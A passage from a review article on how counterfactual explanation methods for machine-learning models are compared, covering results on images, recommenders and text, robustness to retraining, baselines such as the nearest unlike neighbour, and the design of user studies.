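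When AReS succeeded, its counterfactuals were closer to the original cases than those of the other methods. This may only mean that a fixed change works for people who were already near the model's decision boundary. The same caution applies to T-CREx, which generates rules for subgroups. Its counterfactuals were closer and more plausible than GLANCE's, but it very rarely succeeded.

### Images: often no counterfactual at all

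An image classifier usually has many categories, so a method may have to turn a 7 into a 3, a 6 or any other digit. In the 2026 reproducibility study *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five implementations on every possible target. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), with 100 images for each target and nine neural networks.

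| Method | Digits: targets reached | Digits: images with at least one target reached | Photographs: targets reached | Photographs: images with at least one target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

The alibi-Proto-CF method always reaches some other category, but it fails on about a third of requests for a specific one. A counterfactual that turns a digit into a 9 doesn't tell a person why the classifier didn't label it as a 3.

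Success also depended on the pair of categories. PIECE, which Keane helped design, turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Kareem and colleagues attribute failures to time limits, searches that got stuck, and bugs in the original code. Time limits were only part of the problem, because PIECE still turned a 7 into a 6 in just 17% of the attempts that did not run out of time. In their conclusion, they nevertheless name PIECE among the methods with strong results on validity, which is hard to reconcile with its 27% success rate on digits.

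Three of the five implementations compared use the software framework PyTorch and the other two use Keras, so Kareem and colleagues had to train most of the networks twice, once in each framework. The two versions differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points, so some of the differences between methods may come from the networks.

One result does match CEL. The method behind alibi-Proto-CF, which Furman and colleagues call CEGP, was the slowest in both comparisons.

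Kareem and colleagues also calculated several plausibility scores for the same images. One, IM1, measures whether a network trained on the target category reconstructs the counterfactual better than one trained on the original category. Another measures how similar the counterfactual is to real images of the target category. These two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01 for digits and −0.07 for photographs).

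A third score, Moran's I, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values, so it can detect speckled or checkerboard patterns. Its agreement with the similarity score was weak (0.26 and 0.17) and came mainly from alibi-Proto-CF doing poorly on both. That method did best on IM1, so a designer could report it as the most or the least plausible of the five just by choosing the score. Kareem and colleagues leave to future work a user study that could show whether people agree with any of these scores.

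### Recommender systems: success at the cost of huge explanations

In a recommender system, a counterfactual explanation points to past behaviour, as in "if you hadn't rated these two films, we wouldn't have recommended this one." In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods on six recommenders, with data on fashion, films and music. They measured how well each method could remove recommended items from a short list and how much of the data it had to change.

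Higher success rates often came with less sparse explanations. One of the recommenders works on a network of links between users and the films they have rated. For this recommender, C2Explainer removed the chosen film from the top three about 98% of the time, but it changed roughly 222,000 links on average in a dataset of 575,000, too many for a user to read as an explanation. UNR-Explainer changed about one link and succeeded 19% of the time.

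This contrast may come partly from the experiment's design, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned each method's settings for success rather than sparsity. The trade-off also didn't always hold. On the fashion data, UNR-Explainer changed about two links and succeeded more often than a method that changed about 25.

Results from a small dataset did not always carry over to larger ones. GREASE succeeded 85% of the time on the fashion data but only 19% on the film data. Three methods ran out of memory on at least one of the larger datasets. LXR, which does most of its computation in advance, took a few thousandths of a second per explanation, while CF² took 28 minutes to explain one list of music recommendations.

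LXR also did as well as its designers had reported, at least on a standard recommender. On a newer type, an older method called LIME-RS beat it by a wide margin, so even a reproducible result may not hold for a different model.

### Text: natural sentences that change nothing

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, so a counterfactual for "I liked the movie" might be "I hated the movie". Another predicted whether a sentence answered a question. Each method edited 1,000 texts from each dataset.

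The plausibility score was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, in this case GPT-2. Lower values indicate more natural text.

| Method | Reviews: valid | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: valid | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
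| FIZLE-guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

HotFlip and CLOSS use the classifier's internal calculations to find the word replacements that most affect its output. CLOSS considers only replacements that a language model finds likely in that position. Polyjuice and the two versions of FIZLE have a language model write the new text. These three methods produced more natural sentences, but on the question data most of those sentences left the classifier's answer unchanged.

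Some of this gap reflects the methods' different access to the classifier. HotFlip and CLOSS can use its internal calculations to search for a swap that changes the output, while the language models in Polyjuice and FIZLE have no access to those calculations. A bank that buys its model from another firm may also lack that access, and so might be unable to use CLOSS. The figures for FIZLE are also dated, because McAleese and Keane ran it on GPT-4 Turbo, and a current language model might do considerably better.

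### How much of the 2021 complaint still stands

Keane and colleagues complained in 2021 that only 40% of method papers compared methods. Such comparisons are now much easier, because designers can install a library, add their own method and test it against ten or more others on the same data. Some researchers have also compared existing methods without proposing a new one, including Kareem and colleagues, and McAleese and Keane. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 count, so it is unclear how many designers use these libraries when they publish.

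The request for standard scores has had less effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure proximity with L1 distance, while Furman and colleagues combine Euclidean distance with a count of changed categories. The plausibility scores differ even more. None of the five comparisons described in most detail here (CARLA, CEL and those for images, recommenders and text) reports relative distance, one of the four scores that Keane and colleagues proposed. Researchers now often report how many cases a method fails on, which is part of what Keane and colleagues wanted coverage to measure. However, they usually count any valid counterfactual as a success, which would include "no telephone".

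None of these five comparisons had participants, so the complaint about users still applies in full. No user experiment described earlier is known to have compared any two of the 14 methods in CEL with each other. Only two of the 14, CEM and Wachter and colleagues' method, appeared in those experiments, and CEL's main figure omits both.

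## What a comparison must show before a practitioner can choose

Practitioners can now run a dozen counterfactual methods on their own data, but they have little information to help them choose one. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement, well documented or popular than because research supported it. Eight of the 34 respondents said they hadn't known which method to choose, and nine said they hadn't known how to set its parameters. Only four had checked the explanations with a user study.

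These 34 people are not typical practitioners. Twenty-four worked at universities and six in industry, and only nine had used counterfactuals. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, so difficulty choosing could be more common than the survey suggests. Even without that bias, eight out of 34 is compatible with a true share between about 12% and 40%.

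Practitioners can reasonably pick the best-documented method if nothing else distinguishes the candidates. A comparison could give them a better reason to choose one, but it would have to meet seven conditions.

### The same model, data and permitted changes

Researchers have to run all the methods on the same model, data and cases, and forbid the same changes to a person's features for every method. In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024), Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski ran nine methods on several datasets, including one on reoffending. There, FACE, which picks similar people from the data who got the other outcome, produced ten counterfactuals per person, nearly all of them valid. Once the researchers discarded those that changed a person's age, sex, race or degree of charge, an average of 0.45 of the ten remained. DiCE kept all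 20 of its counterfactuals. If they had allowed every change, both methods would have looked almost perfect.

The bank may also retrain its model before the applicant reapplies. If the new model requires $46,000 instead of $45,000, the bank will refuse her again even though she followed the explanation and added exactly $5,000.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared two simpler methods with six designed to keep counterfactuals working after a model changes. They generated counterfactuals on four datasets, changed each model in eight ways, such as retraining it on a random resample of the data, and checked which counterfactuals still worked. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, only 52% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked.

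Designers had already published robustness results for the six methods, but each had chosen which changes to test against. The designers of APΔS, for example, wanted its counterfactuals to withstand small changes to a network's weights. On breast cancer data, 94% of them did, but only 11% still worked after Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the same network from a different random start. The 11% figure is the relevant one for a bank that regularly retrains its model from scratch.

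### Failures have to count

Averages taken only over a method's successes can hide many failures. On wine-quality data, a method called ROAR-LIME returned a candidate counterfactual for every case, but only 72.8% of these were valid for the original model. Of the valid ones, 93.1% stayed valid after the later changes to the model, which is close to the rate for the best methods. Overall, ROAR-LIME gave a lasting counterfactual in 67.8% of cases, while looking up the nearest unlike neighbour gave one in 82.0%.

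Counting failures can change which method a practitioner chooses. Suppose a bank tries two explanation methods on 1,000 refused applicants and has an agreed test of whether an explanation is acceptable.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get an explanation | 950 (95%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of those explanations that are acceptable | 70% | 90% |
| Applicants with an acceptable explanation | 665 (66.5%) | 540 (54%) |
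| Applicants with an unacceptable explanation | 285 | 60 |
| Applicants with no explanation | 50 | 400 |

The share of explanations that are good is 20 percentage points higher for B, but A gives a good explanation to 125 more of the 1,000 applicants. A also gives 225 more people a bad explanation, so the bank has to decide how much harm that does. If a good explanation earns one point, a missing one earns nothing, and a bad one loses c points, A scores 665 − 285c and B scores 540 − 60c. A is better only if c is below about 0.56. A bank that thinks a bad explanation does as much harm as a good one does good should choose B.

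### A lead that holds across datasets

A method that does better on one dataset may not do better on another. The table shows how often APΔS and the nearest unlike neighbour gave a counterfactual that was valid and stayed valid, averaged over all the model changes in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison.

| Dataset | APΔS | Nearest unlike neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 53.1% | 94.8% |
| Diabetes | 83.5% | 85.9% |
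| Wine quality | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| HELOC | 93.8% | 83.1% |

The neighbour averages about 86% and the other method about 81%. This five-point lead is almost no help in predicting the result on a fifth dataset, because the neighbour leads by 42 points on one dataset and trails by 14 on another. Even a win on all four datasets wouldn't be conclusive, since if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all four one time in eight.

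Sometimes every method does worse on the same dataset. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), all the methods had much lower validity on the Power dataset than on Concrete. A shared drop need not change the ranking, but it means a bank can't expect to match a published validity figure on its own data. The bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the candidate methods on its own model and past applicants, which the new libraries make fairly easy.

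### Scores that predict something for people

A bank that runs its own comparison still has to decide which scores matter. Liedeker and colleagues found that common scores matched people's ratings only weakly, and that the relationship varied by dataset. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating each score as a hypothesis about a particular task. For instance, one could test whether applicants who receive sparser counterfactuals are more likely to get the loan next time. If they are, designers could use sparsity as a stand-in for that outcome. The relationship should also hold for methods not used to establish it, because otherwise it may not help in judging a new method.

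A score that works for one task can be misleading for another. An applicant has no use for a counterfactual that changes her race, so a score for her task should penalise it. An auditor looking for discrimination might consider the same counterfactual the most important finding, and would miss it if the method never changed race.

### A baseline that is hard to beat

Comparisons should include the nearest unlike neighbour because it takes little computation and often does well. Kostrzewa and Zięba's nearest-unlike-neighbour lookup took about four milliseconds per case. It gave lasting counterfactuals more often than RBR, a method designed for robustness, on all four datasets, although RBR's counterfactuals required smaller changes. Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods, but none was a plain lookup like this, so we can't tell from their results how much the more elaborate methods improve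 on one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes NICE, a slightly better baseline that starts from the neighbour and tries copying only some of its values into the original case. Suppose the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour earns $36,000 and has spent three years in the job. NICE might copy only the income, which brings her total to $46,000, enough for approval. She would then read "if you earned $6,000 more" instead of a description of somebody else. NICE can always fall back on the neighbour's full record, so it never fails to find a counterfactual, though the full record may include changes she can't make.

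If a new method can't beat these two, a practitioner has little reason to install it.

### A user study of the finalists

To learn which method helps applicants most, researchers have to test the methods on people, but testing every method this way would be expensive. As a second invented example, take 14 methods, as many as Furman and colleagues compared. They form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs. Suppose people answer 60% of questions about the model correctly with one method and 65% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each group needs

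n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 people

if each person answers one question. With one group per method, that makes about 20,600 people. And with 91 comparisons at the usual significance level, four or five would come out significant on average even if all the methods were equally good.

Asking each person more questions greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If everyone answered 20, and people's underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about 135 people per group would be enough, or 1,900 in total. A large project could run a study of that size once, but not for every dataset and every kind of task. Asking more questions also doesn't help when an outcome can be observed only once per person, such as whether a rejected applicant acts on the explanation of her rejection.

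Computed scores therefore have to narrow the field before a user study. A plain fault, such as finding no explanation for half the applicants, rules out a method whatever people think of its explanations, so a score that detects one doesn't also have to predict an effect on people. A bank shouldn't reject a method for a slightly larger average distance, because nobody has shown that applicants would be worse off. Comparing two finalists and the nearest unlike neighbour would then require about 4,400 people answering one question each, or about 400 answering 20 each, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

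The participants should also resemble the eventual users. Stefanowski describes an online survey in which 148 people saw explanations of why an image classifier had recognised an animal. They didn't know which of three methods had produced each explanation, and could choose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. But ACE won for pictures of bison, and people with no experience of explanation methods preferred it to ProtoPNet. A company with lay customers could therefore choose the wrong method if it looked only at the totals. The survey recorded only preferences, and none of the three methods produces counterfactuals, but totals could easily mislead in the same way in a comparison of methods that do.

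### A rule for trade-offs, set in advance

The shortlisted methods will probably have different strengths, so the practitioner needs a rule for weighing those strengths. The table shows some of Kostrzewa and Zięba's results on HELOC. RobX appears twice because they ran it with two settings.

| Method | Cases with a lasting counterfactual | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 93.8% | 0.363 |
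| Wachter and colleagues | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 |

A bank might require counterfactuals to last in at least 90% of cases and then choose the method with the smallest changes, which is APΔS. If it required 95%, it would choose BetaRCE by the same rule, with changes two and a half times as large. Both thresholds sound sensible, so anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose which method wins. Some choices need no such rule. In the table, the strict version of RobX requires much larger changes than the balanced version and is no more robust on this dataset.

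The rule should also reflect the interests of the person who has to make the changes. An applicant cares how hard she has to work, though the bank may not. The two-step model in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* is one rule that would account for this, because it includes personal limits and weights.

### Whether one benchmark could serve everyone

Some researchers doubt that a general comparison could meet these conditions. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not advocate a universal benchmark, because people, tasks and goals differ between fields. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that results tend not to hold outside the context of the original evaluation, and that researchers should test methods in a realistic version of the setting where people will use them. *A Review on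 Empirical Studies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that the effectiveness of explanation methods varies significantly between use cases.

There may be fewer kinds of task than settings, so practitioners may not need a separate study for every setting. If they did, most would never have one and would go back to choosing by documentation and popularity. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for six purposes, including improving a model, auditing it and supporting a decision. Each expert considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending.

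The experts' ratings depended on the purpose but not significantly on the application. Completeness, for example, averaged 4.37 out of 5 for auditing but 3.11 for decision support. This suggests that auditors in banks and hospitals might be able to share a benchmark, while an auditor and a loan officer in the same bank might need different ones.

The evidence is fairly weak. Liao and colleagues had about seven experts per application, so they could easily have missed a real difference between loans and medicine. They also surveyed 32 ordinary users, but only about investment. Both groups gave opinions about what matters rather than doing a task. The list of purposes leaves out contesting a decision, which a refused applicant may want to do.

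A single ranking of methods for everybody seems out of reach, but a shared computational benchmark for plain faults is feasible, since an invalid counterfactual is a failure in nearly any setting. Researchers could add one set of user studies for each common kind of task. A bank would then only have to judge whether its applicants resemble the participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues may not object to this, because they list the design of "gold standard" benchmarks among the field's open problems.

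### Picking among several methods' outputs

A practitioner may not have to choose just one method. Stępka and colleagues propose running several methods on each case and picking the best counterfactual from the combined results. They argue that no method is best on every metric and that people choose badly from too many options, so software should do most of the selection.

In one example, nine methods returned 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old in US census data. Removing the five that did not change the model's prediction and another 18 that changed race, sex or native country left 59. The researchers scored these on three criteria: closeness to the original, closeness to other people in the data, and the share of nearby people whom the model puts in the wanted class. For 46 of the 59, some other candidate was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Removing these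 left 13, known as the Pareto front. The procedure then combines the best value of each criterion into an imaginary ideal counterfactual and selects the candidate nearest to it.

The winner changed only the 24-year-old's capital gains, raising them from zero to $17,327. The change did well on the computed scores, but few people that age could act on it.

On four datasets, the procedure always found a valid counterfactual without forbidden changes, and it had the best average rank over seven scores. However, it selected counterfactuals using three of those scores, and the researchers did not test the results with users. Its rule for trade-offs is explicit but somewhat arbitrary, since it treats the three criteria as equally important. When the researchers measured distance from the ideal differently, the average number of changed features on German credit data fell from 6.1 to 4.4. The argument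 about too many options is a good reason not to show people 82 counterfactuals, but it isn't evidence that one is better than three.

Combining methods can still help a lot, as the invented methods A and B show. Suppose the bank uses B first, then A for the 400 applicants for whom B finds nothing. If A does as well on them as on everyone else, 806 applicants get an acceptable explanation, 174 get an unacceptable one and 20 get none. That beats A alone on all three counts. A would probably do worse on these harder cases, so the real gain would be smaller. In a comparison, the combination counts as one more method, and it has to beat both the best single method and the nearest unlike neighbour in tests with users.

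### Keane and colleagues' programme

In their 2021 survey, Keane and colleagues proposed a research programme that would meet some of these conditions. They wanted broad user tests of counterfactuals in many fields, along with experiments on four narrower questions:

- Do people find closer counterfactuals better, and which distance measure best matches their judgment?
- How many features can a counterfactual change before people struggle to understand it, and does the number differ between fields?
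- How do people react to changes in different kinds of feature, such as those they can act on, and does expertise make a difference?
- Can people recognise out-of-distribution counterfactuals, and what do they think of them?

The answers would show which computed scores deserve attention, so the programme mainly addresses the condition that scores predict something for people. Two of the four standard scores that Keane and colleagues proposed bear on other conditions: coverage, which counts failures, and relative distance, which uses the nearest unlike neighbour as a baseline. They also asked for more comparative testing, but the experiments they outlined would check the scores, not choose between two shortlisted methods. They did not say how large or consistent a lead should be, or how to weigh one score against another.

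They acknowledged other gaps, including whether the explanations are faithful to the model and robust, and how fast the methods run. The faithfulness gap is the least serious for counterfactuals, because anyone can feed the altered case back into the model and see whether the output changes.

They also left out actionability, and researchers still don't seem to agree on which features people can change. On the same census data, Stępka and colleagues forbade changes to race, sex and native country but allowed changes to age, while Pawelczyk and colleagues forbade changes to age, sex and race.

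Leaving out robustness matters more, because it can make the proposed scores misleading. On HELOC, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method have a relative distance of about 0.51, which makes them roughly twice as close as real cases. Those from the balanced version of RobX score about 1.12, which makes them look worse than a simple lookup. But if the bank then changed its model, an applicant who had followed Wachter and colleagues' method would have only about an even chance of approval, while one who had followed RobX would almost certainly be approved.
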